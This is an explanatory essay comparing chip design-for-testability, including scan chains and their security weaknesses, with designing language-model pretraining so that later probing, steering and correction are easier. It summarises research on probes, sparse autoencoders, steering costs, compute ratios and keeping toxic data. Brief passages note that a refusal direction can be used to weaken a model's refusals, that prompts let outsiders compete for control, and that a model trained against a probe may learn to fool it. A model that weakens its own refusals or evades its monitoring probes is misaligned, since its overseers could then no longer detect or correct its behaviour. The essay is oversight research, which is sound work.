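# Designing pretraining so that later oversight and correction are easier

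## What chip designers do, and what it would mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers choose a network and a body of text, run a long and expensive training process through which the model acquires its abilities, and then find out what it can do. Most of the work of inspecting, steering, correcting or restricting the model begins only after pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, and relies on tools that pretraining was not designed to support. Designing pretraining for oversight means considering that later work when choosing the documents, the shape of the network, what it learns besides prediction, and how long to train it.

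Chip makers have faced a similar problem for half a century. They respond with design for testability, which means setting aside part of a chip for circuitry that does nothing for the customer but lets engineers check whether the chip works. It is a well-documented case of an industry planning for inspection at the design stage, and its overhead and side effects are known.

### Why a finished chip is hard to test

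A speck of dust on a silicon wafer can ruin a chip, so a factory has to test every chip it makes. Testing early saves money. *Introduction to Design For Testability (DFT) & Manufacturing Test*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin (McDermott, 2018), puts the cost of catching a fault at one to ten cents while the chip is still on the wafer, one to ten dollars once it is on a circuit board, and $100 to $1,000 once it is in the field. Engineers call this tenfold rise from stage to stage the rule of ten (*VLSI Test Principles and Architectures*).

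To test a chip, engineers need a model of what can go wrong. The usual one is the stuck-at fault model, which assumes that any defect leaves some point in the circuit permanently at 0 or permanently at 1. McDermott describes this assumption as "Not quite true, but works well in practice". It is useful because it gives engineers a finite list of faults to test for, two for each point in the circuit.

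A chip contains logic gates, whose outputs depend only on their present inputs, and flip-flops, each of which stores one bit and updates it when the clock ticks. The chip's state is the contents of all its flip-flops. The points inside a chip are hard to reach because a tester can touch only the pins. Pins are scarce because they sit along the edge of the chip, so their number grows with its width while the number of transistors grows with its area. *Design Verification & Testing*, course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives a figure of about 11,000 transistors per pin, based on industry projections from the late 1990s. *Enhancing Test Efficiency through Automated ATPG-Aware Lightweight Scan Instrumentation* (Paria, Ferdous and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard benchmark circuit with 49 inputs, 31 outputs and 6,062 flip-flops. To check one gate deep inside such a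 circuit, the tester must find a sequence of inputs that puts the chip into a suitable state, and any wrong bit must then reach an output pin before other logic masks it.

Test engineers call the two missing properties observability and controllability. McDermott defines observability as how easily one can observe a point in the circuit by watching the output pins, and controllability as how easily one can force that point to 0 or 1 by driving the input pins. *Design for Testability* (Abraham, 2020) defines them almost identically. Software can score every wire in a design on both, so the designer can see where extra circuitry would help most.

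### A scan chain, step by step

The standard remedy is the scan chain, which Williams and Angell proposed in 1973, according to UMBC's *Design for Testability and Scan*. The designer puts a multiplexer, a two-way switch, in front of every flip-flop. In normal mode the switch passes the flip-flop its ordinary data from the logic, and in test mode it passes the output of the neighbouring flip-flop. In test mode, the flip-flops therefore form a single line with a scan-in pin at one end and a scan-out pin at the other, and each clock tick moves every bit one place along. The scan-in and scan-out pins can double as ordinary pins, so the only extra pin a chip strictly needs is the one that selects the mode.

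For example, a chain might have three flip-flops, A, B and C, in that order. In normal operation, A takes the opposite of C's bit, B takes A's bit, and C takes the output of an AND gate fed by A and B. If a defect has left that gate's output stuck at 1, the fault shows only when the correct output is 0, so the engineer chooses the state A=1, B=0. The first bit sent travels furthest, to C, so the tester sends 0, 0, 1.

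| Clock tick | Mode | Bit at scan-in | A B C in a sound chip | A B C in the faulty chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | test | 0 | 0 ? ? | 0 ? ? |
| 2 | test | 0 | 0 0 ? | 0 0 ? |
| 3 | test | 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 4 | normal | none | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |

The tester loads the state in three clock ticks. It then switches to normal mode for the fourth tick, so the logic runs once and the flip-flops store its outputs. Back in test mode, the tester reads the bits from the scan-out pin, starting with C. A working chip gives 0, 1, 1, and the faulty one gives 1, 1, 1. The next pattern is loaded as these bits are read out.

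Before any of this, the tester checks the chain itself by sending the pattern 00110011… through it and seeing whether it comes out unchanged. With *n* flip-flops and *v* test patterns, the whole procedure takes (*v* + 2)*n* + *v* + 4 clock ticks, or 1,004,504 for 2,000 flip-flops and 500 patterns. This is slow, but the engineer can set the chip to any state directly instead of searching for a sequence of inputs that reaches it. The same UMBC notes include an example of a small counter with two flip-flops and 42 possible stuck-at faults, six of which no sequence of ordinary inputs can reveal. With scan, twelve patterns for the logic plus the check on the chain expose all 42.

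### What scan costs, and why manufacturers pay

In the 130-nanometre cell library that Paria and colleagues used, a plain flip-flop takes up 20.02 square micrometres and a scan flip-flop 26.28, or 31 per cent more. The increase over a whole chip is smaller, since much of the area is logic and wiring. Agrawal and Bushnell (2001), in *Design for Testability (DFT)*, put the overhead at about 10 per cent in area and 5 per cent in speed. It was higher in their own measured example, a chip of 2,000 gates, where scan added 16.9 per cent to the area and slowed the clock by 13 per cent. Careful layout reduced those figures only to 11.9 and 9 per cent.

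On another benchmark circuit, with 179 flip-flops, Agrawal and Bushnell show what the money buys. Without scan, the test software found tests for 70.0 per cent of the stuck-at faults after 5,533 seconds of computing. With scan it reached 99.1 per cent in 5 seconds. (The tests themselves grew from 414 clock ticks to 105,662, so part of the saving in thought comes back as time on the test machine.)

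Enlarging a chip raises its cost by a greater percentage than its area, because fewer chips fit on a wafer and each is more likely to have a defect. In an example from UMBC's *Test Economics*, extra circuitry that makes a chip 10 per cent larger raises its cost by 15 per cent, from 40 cents to 46. Shipping bad chips also costs money. *Test Economics* analyses 18,466 IBM chips, each with 5,280 scan latches, of which about 23.8 per cent were defective. According to a model fitted to the data, tests that covered 99.79 per cent of stuck-at faults would let through 168 bad chips per million. Buyers of commercial chips consider anything above 500 per million unacceptable. At McDermott's prices, one additional field failure per thousand chips costs at least ten cents a chip, compared with six cents for the extra circuitry in the example.

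Designers can provide less access than this, or more. Abraham reports that self-test circuitry on Intel's 80386 processor took only 1.8 per cent of the area, though it reached only about half of the transistor sites. Going beyond scan took much more area. Paria and colleagues added logic to chips that already had scan, to reach the points that scan serves badly. Their most effective arrangement cut the number of test patterns by 32 per cent on average, and the circuits grew to 1.53 times their former area.

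### The same door, from the other side

Other people can also use the pin that lets an engineer read every flip-flop. *Secure Scan* (Yang, Wu and Karri, 2005) recounts how people used the test port to read the secret keys that several models of satellite television receiver stored for decrypting paid channels. The paper also shows that leaving the key out of the scan chain gives little protection. It describes an attack on a chip running AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds and whose security depends on nobody seeing the intermediate results. The attacker feeds in a chosen input, runs the chip for one clock tick, then switches to test mode and shifts out the partly scrambled state after a single round. By comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs, the attacker can work out which bits of the stream matter, and then the key. The attack needs 544 chosen inputs on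 average.

Disconnecting the scan chain after the factory test would stop this, but it would also stop anyone from diagnosing the chip in use. Yang and colleagues instead give the chip two modes, one in which an engineer can scan everything but the real key stays disconnected, and another in which the key is connected but scanning is off. The only way back to the first mode is to power the chip down, which clears its registers. This increased the area of four versions of the AES chip by between 0.15 and 1.64 per cent.

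Other fixes have worked less well. *Scan Chain Based Attacks and Countermeasures* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared fourteen protected designs. One scrambled the output by hiding inverters at secret places in the scan chain, but attackers found them by resetting every flip-flop to zero and reading the output. When designers made the chip wipe its state on entering test mode, attackers stopped switching modes and fed their chosen data in through the chain. *Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip* (2024) still described the available protections as limited or rather costly.

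### What there is to see inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. A large model has billions or even trillions of parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance. They start with random values, have the model predict the next word of some real text, and use a separate algorithm to nudge every parameter so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. They repeat this trillions of times.

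The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the loss. For a text of *N* words (strictly tokens, which are words or pieces of words) it is

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(correct next word | text so far),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula mentions whether a person can follow how the model arrived at *p*.

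Language models are trained in phases. Pretraining runs over a huge corpus and uses most of the data. Midtraining is a short stretch late in pretraining that uses selected material. Post-training then turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant, using examples of good answers and feedback on the model's own answers. Post-hoc methods inspect or edit a finished model that wasn't prepared for them, and the tools below began as post-hoc methods.

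While the model processes an input, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, for each word. These numbers are called activations. A single number usually doesn't stand for one concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, reports that single units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Many concepts do seem to correspond to a direction, which is a particular pattern across the whole list. If *h* is the list of activations and *d* is the pattern for "this text is in French", then multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products, written *h*·*d*, gives a number that is high for French text and low otherwise.

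The leading explanation for why models represent concepts as directions rather than single neurons is superposition. A list of a thousand numbers has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Since any one sentence involves few of the concepts a model has learned, the network can represent more concepts than it has neurons with only a little interference. This interference comes from the overlap between directions, called entanglement, and it makes editing messy. For example, if the directions for "French" and "formal" each have length 1 and overlap by 0.3, adding 10 units of French to the activations also raises the reading for formality by 3.

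Three tools use directions. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from activations with known labels, say a thousand passages about chemistry and a thousand about other things, and finds the direction that best separates them. It can show that the information is present, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, so a successful probe does not prove that the model uses that information. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *αd* while the model runs, where *α* sets the strength of the push, and the output shifts towards the concept. Probes and steering directions require somebody to have thought of the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, with a narrower purpose, that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, under a penalty on how many it uses at once. Researchers then look at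 what each dictionary entry responds to and try to name it.

### How far the analogy goes

In a language model, activations correspond to the contents of the flip-flops, probing to scan-out, and steering to scan-in. The overhead is compute, parameters, labelling effort, or worse predictions, instead of chip area and clock speed. The economic argument also applies, at least in outline, because a developer who discovers after pretraining that some capability cannot be cleanly removed may have to repeat the most expensive phase of the work.

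A developer who holds a language model, though, can already read and overwrite every parameter and activation, which is more than a scan chain offers. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron, but adds that all these numbers still do not amount to an explanation. A chip engineer who reads a bit from a flip-flop knows from the blueprint what that bit is for, but nobody drew a blueprint for a language model. Observability in a model therefore has to mean how well an outsider who already has the raw numbers can tell what the system is doing, which is more demanding than what it means for chips. Controllability likewise means being able to change the behaviour one intended to change, which is much harder than changing a number.

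In the three-flip-flop example, the engineer knew from the blueprint that C should hold 0. Software computed the expected values for every pattern in IBM's tests. It could also calculate what share of stuck-at faults the tests covered, because these can be listed (375,142 possible faults on that chip). A language model has no such blueprint, so there is no correct value for an activation. There is also no list of possible faults, so developers cannot calculate a coverage figure such as 99.79 per cent for an inspection. They can write down how an assistant should behave, but that does not determine what any internal number should be.

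Scan testing detects chips that differ from their design, but copies of a model are identical. A model with a bad trait is more like a chip whose design is wrong. McDermott's example is the division error in an Intel processor, which nobody caught until more than a million units had shipped and which cost the company well over $450 million. A test that only compared each chip with the design would have passed chips with this error.

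Engineers usually insert scan after they have verified that the circuit works, and the gates stay where they are. If a designer adds structure to a model before pretraining, however, training will rearrange everything around it in whatever way lowers the loss. Suppose a designer reserves one position in a layer for "this text is about chemistry" and rewards the network for filling it in correctly. The position may become perfectly accurate while the rest of the layer carries the same information by other routes. The designer could then read the position, but overwriting it would not change the output. Quanta Magazine describes similar redundancy in trained models, including separate clusters of components that do exactly the same job, and cases where researchers switched off one part and other parts took over its function. Such redundancy can arise simply because nothing in the loss penalises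 it. A designer therefore cannot infer that a structure does its job from its presence, and has to test it after training by intervening on it and watching the output.

Language models have almost the same security problem as chips. Someone else can weaken a model's refusals using the same direction that a developer uses to strengthen them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep such controls private, much as a chip in secure mode disables its scan pins. If the company publishes the parameters, it can no longer restrict access, because anyone who has them can run the model in any mode.

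## Deciding what must be visible and changeable, and measuring the cost

Adding structure to a pretraining run has drawbacks, so anyone planning a run should first ask whether existing post-hoc methods, which work on finished models, are good enough. Some researchers think these methods are unreliable because ordinary training does nothing to make a model fit the explanations that people later draw from it. Others think it is better to start with a finished model because its concepts already exist.

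### The case against explaining a model afterwards

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for training language models with explanations built in. They work at Guide Labs, which trains models this way, including Steerling-8B. Post-hoc methods try to recover meaningful units from a model's activations, on the assumption that the activations split into such units even though nothing in training required them to.

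A common doubt about probes is that they cannot prove a model uses the information they detect. Madsen and colleagues strengthen this doubt by citing experiments in which probes scored well even on randomised embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words). They also point out that two equally accurate models can work differently inside and yield contradictory explanations of the same input, so a developer who has worked out how one model works may have to start again with the next.

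*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions. The researchers made artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200, then trained four designs of autoencoder to recover the set. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent. An autoencoder that reproduces a model's activations fairly well could therefore still miss a rare but dangerous concept.

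Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones. In the most successful restricted version, every dictionary direction started at random and had to stay near its starting point. A language model that read descriptions of this version's dictionary entries predicted which passages would activate them with 87 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for a fully trained autoencoder. A single entry detected a known concept, such as sentiment, with 69 per cent accuracy, against 72 per cent for the trained version. In a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its inhabitants speak French, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

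Calling that version "random" is slightly generous, because its directions only had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical. A direction can do that and still have an overlap of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its starting point, so the directions had plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. Detection with a single entry hardly suffered, probably because some of the 73,728 entries will match almost any concept by chance. The researchers present these results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders as such, which seems right. A good score on these tests is weak evidence that the dictionary lists what the model actually uses.

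### Five conditions for a trustworthy explanation

Madsen and colleagues propose five conditions that an explanation should meet. Suppose a model has an internal variable labelled "sports", and the explanation is that this variable added 2 points to the model's score for "goal" as the next word.

- Nativeness: the variable must be part of the computation that produces the score. The reserved chemistry position imagined in the previous section fails here, because overwriting it leaves the output unchanged.
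- Agreement: the explanation must predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. Switching "sports" off should lower the score by 2, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the edit must put the model into a kind of state that it met in training. If a researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with zeros, and the model has never seen zeros there, the result may only reflect how the model handles nonsense.
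- Interpretation: the label must describe what the variable carries. If "sports" also carries information about gender, every edit may go as predicted while the label misleads the reader.
- Coverage: the labelled variables must together account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation must report what is left over.

A designer can easily guarantee agreement by making the final score a sum of contributions from concepts, since removing a term changes the sum by exactly that term. But this covers only the last step of the computation. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers identified the text as being about sport, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

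Madsen and colleagues prefer to build the structure in during pretraining, because that is when the model forms its representations. They accept that developers could instead apply the conditions during fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model), but with weaker guarantees.

### The case for working on the finished model

Goodfire, another interpretability company, takes the same fact as a reason to wait until post-training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company also wants to shape what a model learns, but it expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, when most of the model's concepts have formed and researchers can use tools to name them. The remaining job is to "sculpt out from the block of marble provided by pretraining".

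Goodfire's example is a model that trains on mathematics written in pirate-speak and learns both. A sparse autoencoder can split each training update into named parts, so that a developer could keep the mathematics and drop the pirate-speak. Deleting the pirate-speak direction from the update fails because the model learns the habit another way, but Goodfire reports that other algorithms work. Goodfire also used a probe for made-up facts as a reward in post-training. To stop the model learning to fool the probe, the researchers ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, and it could still detect made-up facts in the trained model after billions of tokens. Goodfire says current techniques handle relatively simple behaviours. The approach also depends on having the right names for the parts, and the random-autoencoder result casts doubt on those names.

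Some independent evidence suggests that finished models already contain useful handles for changing their behaviour. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) examines how post-training teaches models to answer from the text supplied to them. On 137 test questions, a model did this 46.7 per cent of the time before the extra training and 75.9 per cent after it. Steering the original model along a single direction raised the figure to 58.4 per cent, which is 40 per cent of the gain without the extra training, but the rest of the gain still required it. Steering along random directions gave 45.3 per cent. With weaker steering along the chosen direction, answers improved on 10.2 per cent of the questions and got worse on none.

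Developers can also write a better prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. But Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, observe that a model receives instructions and ordinary data through the same channel, so anyone who supplies text can compete with the developer for control. They favour a separate channel, built during pretraining, and report that it withstood attacks that defeated prompting and steering on comparable open models.

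Part of this dispute arises because people have different uses in mind. A prompt or a steering direction may be enough to adjust an assistant's tone. The argument for building in control or interpretability during pretraining is stronger when the control has to withstand an adversary, or when someone must be able to rely on an explanation before acting on it. A developer can find out which case applies by defining what counts as failure, trying the existing tools on the previous finished model, and building in only what those tools fail to provide.

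### Writing a requirement that a model can fail

"The model should be interpretable" is useless as a requirement, because no result would show that it had not been met. Suppose a developer expects to restrict the model's knowledge of virology later. A usable requirement, invented here as an example, might have three parts. A probe must recognise virology with 95 per cent accuracy in journals it was not trained on. Removing the concept must change the model's scores by an amount within 10 per cent of the prediction. The whole arrangement must use at most 3 per cent more compute.

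Observability needs both of the first two numbers. If a variable accounts for 2 points of a score in the explanation but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3, the probe's accuracy isn't enough, since the model evidently has other ways of producing the same output. Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. The developer should also run the same probe on an ordinary model. If its accuracy there is 94 per cent, the special design has raised accuracy by one percentage point.

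For controllability, the useful measure is how much behaviour changes per unit of quality lost. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of making two finished Gemma models express a chosen concept. A language model gave each answer two grades from 0 to 2, one for how clearly the answer expressed the concept and one for whether it still addressed the question. The table gives results for four methods on the smaller model. Its last two columns divide the gain in expression by the loss in relevance.

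| Method | Gain in expression, English | Loss of relevance, English | Gain per point lost, English | Gain per point lost, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Learned steering whose strength varies by word (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Simple difference between average activations (DiffMean) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

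Prompting did by far the least damage relative to its effect, but its effect was weaker than that of the learned steering method. A requirement should therefore state how large an effect is needed, and methods should be compared by the damage they do at that level. The ratio of damage to effect also stops being meaningful for very gentle steering, which sometimes improved other scores. The same study averaged eleven measures of damage, including mathematics, bias and resistance to misuse. On both models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage overall. Changing the language of the questions often left the intended effect intact but made the side effects worse, so testing only on familiar inputs would underestimate the damage.

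Overhead includes extra loss, compute, parameters and labelling. Labelling can be easy to miss because it happens before the run starts. To prepare the data for their separate channel, Castillo and colleagues relied on two models that someone had already paid to train. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on a finished Google model with about four billion parameters, and had another company's model judge the quality of the autoencoder's features.

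### Choosing a fair comparison

Measuring the effect of a design requires a matched baseline, which is a model trained with the same data and compute but without that design. Castillo and colleagues compared their 3-billion-parameter model with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had over twenty times as much training data. The comparison shows how the two models differ, but it can't isolate the effect of the channel. They therefore also trained a 400-million-parameter version alongside an ordinary model with the same recipe and number of parameters.

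Even a carefully matched comparison can mislead if the two losses measure different tasks. During pretraining, Castillo and colleagues' model receives hints computed from the passage it has to predict. These hints alone should make its loss lower than an ordinary model's, so comparing the two losses would make the design seem to leave performance unchanged or even improve it. A fair comparison gives each model only the information it would have in use.

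The overhead also depends on model size. With a fixed list of concepts, the components that Madsen and colleagues add make up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but about 4 per cent in an 8-billion-parameter one. Testing only a tiny model would have greatly exaggerated the overhead at larger sizes, so they trained ordinary and modified models at a range of sizes and compared the trends within each pair.

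The model with the lowest pretraining loss also may not be the best one after fine-tuning. Loss is still the most convenient common measure of how much a design hurts performance, provided that someone converts it into compute.

### From loss to compute

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, do this with a measure called the compute ratio, which they devised to judge GRAM, their method for training removable modules. They record the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit a smooth curve to it:

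*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*),

where *s* is the training step and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are fitted numbers. Turning the curve round gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss *ℓ*:

*S*(*ℓ*) = (*A*/*ℓ*)^(1/*α*) − *s*₀.

The compute ratio is *S*(final loss of the new model) divided by *S*(final loss of the baseline). A ratio of 0.9 means that the baseline had reached the new model's loss after 90 per cent of its own training, so the design has in effect wasted a tenth of the run. (For a capability that the developer wants to remove, a low ratio is the goal.)

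An invented example shows why the raw difference in loss isn't enough. Suppose the baseline finishes 10,000 steps with a loss of 3.981 and the new model finishes with 4.000. If *A* is 10, *α* is 0.1 and *s*₀ is zero, the baseline passed 4.000 at about step 9,540, and the ratio is 0.95. On another set of documents, where loss falls more slowly and *α* is 0.05, the same gap of 0.019 gives a ratio of 0.91. The gap is therefore equivalent to losing about 5% of the baseline's training steps in the first case and 9% in the second.

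Roland and colleagues repeated most of their training runs three times and reported the spread, but their error bars leave out uncertainty in the baseline. The ratio counts steps, so it equals the ratio of total compute only if a step takes the same compute in both designs. If each step of the new design takes 10 per cent more, the developer has to account for that separately.

A planner who has not yet trained a baseline can make a rougher estimate from published scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a model and the amount of data. The usual form is

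*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants, separate from those in the learning curve. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model, because nobody could predict every next word. The rest is reducible. Compute is roughly 6*ND*, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives the best way to divide it between parameters and data. With that division, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −*αβ*/(*α* + *β*). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, list two sets of constants, the original ones from 2022 and their own corrected fit to the same experiments. The exponent works out at −0.155 with the original constants and −0.178 with the corrected ones.

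For example, if the exponent is −0.15 and a design raises reducible loss by 1 per cent, the developer must multiply compute by a factor *k* to cancel the rise, where *k*^(−0.15) = 1/1.01. Solving gives *k* = 1.01^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.07, or about 7 per cent more compute. With the corrected exponent, the increase is closer to 6 per cent.

A small rise in total loss can be a much larger rise in reducible loss. Suppose a design raises a model's total loss by 1 per cent, from 2.00 to 2.02. The original constants put irreducible loss at 1.69, so only 0.31 of the total was reducible, and that part has risen by 6.5 per cent. Cancelling the rise takes about 50 per cent more compute. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, irreducible loss is 1.82, and cancelling the rise takes about 79 per cent more. A designer who reports that a feature raises loss by "only 1 per cent" may therefore be giving up a third or more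 of the training run's compute, and the estimate depends heavily on the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe directly. The compute ratio avoids this problem when a new design does slightly worse than its baseline, because the baseline's learning curve has already passed through the new design's loss.

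## How much unwanted material to keep in the data

Developers usually delete unpleasant text from the data before pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal details, and says filters for individual harms will come later. A model trained on less abuse should produce less of it. But steering the finished model away from abuse requires it to represent abuse clearly, and it may need the deleted text to learn how.

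### Why a rare concept may be hard to steer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed that entanglement is worst for rare concepts. They defined the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to all the others. A value of 1 means that some other concept points in the same direction or exactly the opposite one. Opposites count as entangled because pushing one up pushes the other down.

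The researchers tested the idea on artificial text made with three Markov chains, which are rules for choosing the next symbol based only on the current one. All three chains used the same four symbols, so the model had twelve features to keep apart, but its activations had only four dimensions. Twelve features cannot all have an entanglement below 0.43 in that space. The researchers then made one chain rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained ten models on each mixture. Features from the common chains had an entanglement of about 0.8. Those from the rare chain started higher and fell towards 0.8 as the model saw more examples.

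If toxic language in a cleaned corpus is like the rare chain, its direction will overlap heavily with those of more common concepts, and steering against it will damage ordinary writing. However, the toy result only supports adding enough examples to bring a rare concept's overlap down to the normal level.

### Training on 4chan

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version used the same clean web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the corpus. The models with more 4chan therefore trained on more text overall (25.7 billion tokens at 25 per cent, compared with 20.1 billion at 0 per cent), so the clean model is not quite a matched baseline. In a separate comparison at equal numbers of tokens, scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed.

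The researchers trained a probe for toxicity on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Average probe accuracy was only about 0.9 percentage points higher with 25 per cent 4chan data than with none. But more heads had highly accurate probes, which matters because the researchers' steering method changes only the best 30 heads.

The researchers steered the models away from toxicity at three strengths and used software to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The prompts came from Toxigen, whose prompts are about minority groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP), a set of unfinished sentences that tend to lead to toxic endings. The table compares the clean model with the 10 per cent model. Loss was measured on ordinary web text.

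| Steering | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering it was less toxic, scoring 16.3 on Toxigen compared with 36.3 for the clean model, and the loss rose by 0.03 in both. The comparison is less fair at higher strengths because the 4chan model's quality fell about twice as much. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model.

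It is better to compare the models at similar loss. On Toxigen, the 4chan model with medium steering scored 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering scored 19.8 at 2.88, so the 4chan model still has a large advantage. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the same two models scored 14.3 and 13.3, so it has no advantage. The case for keeping toxic text is therefore strongest when light steering is enough.

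The heavy damage done by strong steering also fits poorly with the proposed explanation, since steering along a less entangled direction should do less damage. Perhaps the same steering setting moved the 4chan model's activations further. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model, so the link between the two experiments is still a guess. Better detection can't be the whole explanation either, because the models' ability to recognise toxic text kept improving as the share of 4chan rose, while steered toxicity was lowest at 10 per cent and then went up.

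The benefit was also larger with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, than with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. After direct preference optimisation, the 10 per cent model scored 27.5 on Toxigen and the clean one 38.9. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3. In a test of 200 adversarial prompts, the strongly steered 4chan model gave harmful answers to 38.5 per cent and the clean one to 46 per cent. This 15-prompt difference could easily be due to chance.

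### How many examples are enough

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts, where exposure is easier to count. For relations such as "this musician plays this instrument", they counted how often each subject and its answer, such as Miles Davis and trumpet, appeared together in the training text of three open models. For each relation they looked for one linear map, *Ws* + *b*, from the model's activations for the subject (*s*) to its activations for the answer. They tested the map by using it to edit the activations, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar.

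The success rate of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the names appeared together. Edits worked more than 90 per cent of the time once the average pair in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,000 times for one with 6 billion and 4,000 times for one with 1 billion. It didn't matter when in training the examples came. Below these thresholds, a model could state a fact correctly without representing it in an editable form. For example, stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average, and the 7-billion-parameter model named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but edits succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. A filter that removes most but not all examples of a behaviour might similarly leave the model capable of the behaviour but hard to steer away from it.

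These are correlations, and they concern facts, which models may learn differently from a general quality such as toxicity. But if learning toxicity does depend on the number of examples, 10 per cent would be far more than necessary in a large run. Ten per cent of Li and colleagues' corpus was about 2.2 billion tokens, which would be only about 0.1 per cent of a two-trillion-token corpus.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the steering experiment. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested deletion on its own by removing the toxic sentences, 3.39 per cent of the total, from a small corpus. The resulting model was less biased and performed slightly worse. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but reduced bias less.

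In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained image generators on data with between 0 and 9.6 per cent unsafe pictures. On a set of mostly adversarial prompts, the share of unsafe output rose from 16.6 to 26.4 per cent across that range. The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than the number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6 per cent unsafe output in a corpus of eight million, and 26.2 per cent in a corpus of one million. Deleting all the unsafe pictures gave incomplete protection, since the model trained without them still produced unsafe output, and fine-tuning it on harmless photographs raised the unsafe share by 8.7 percentage points.

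Neither study steered its models, so they confirm only that worse data makes an unsteered model worse, which is the less surprising half of Li and colleagues' result. But they suggest that a very large corpus could contain enough toxic text for steering to work and still be overwhelmingly clean, if a clear representation depends on the number of toxic examples and bad behaviour depends on their proportion. This has not been tested on language models.

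### Withholding hazardous knowledge

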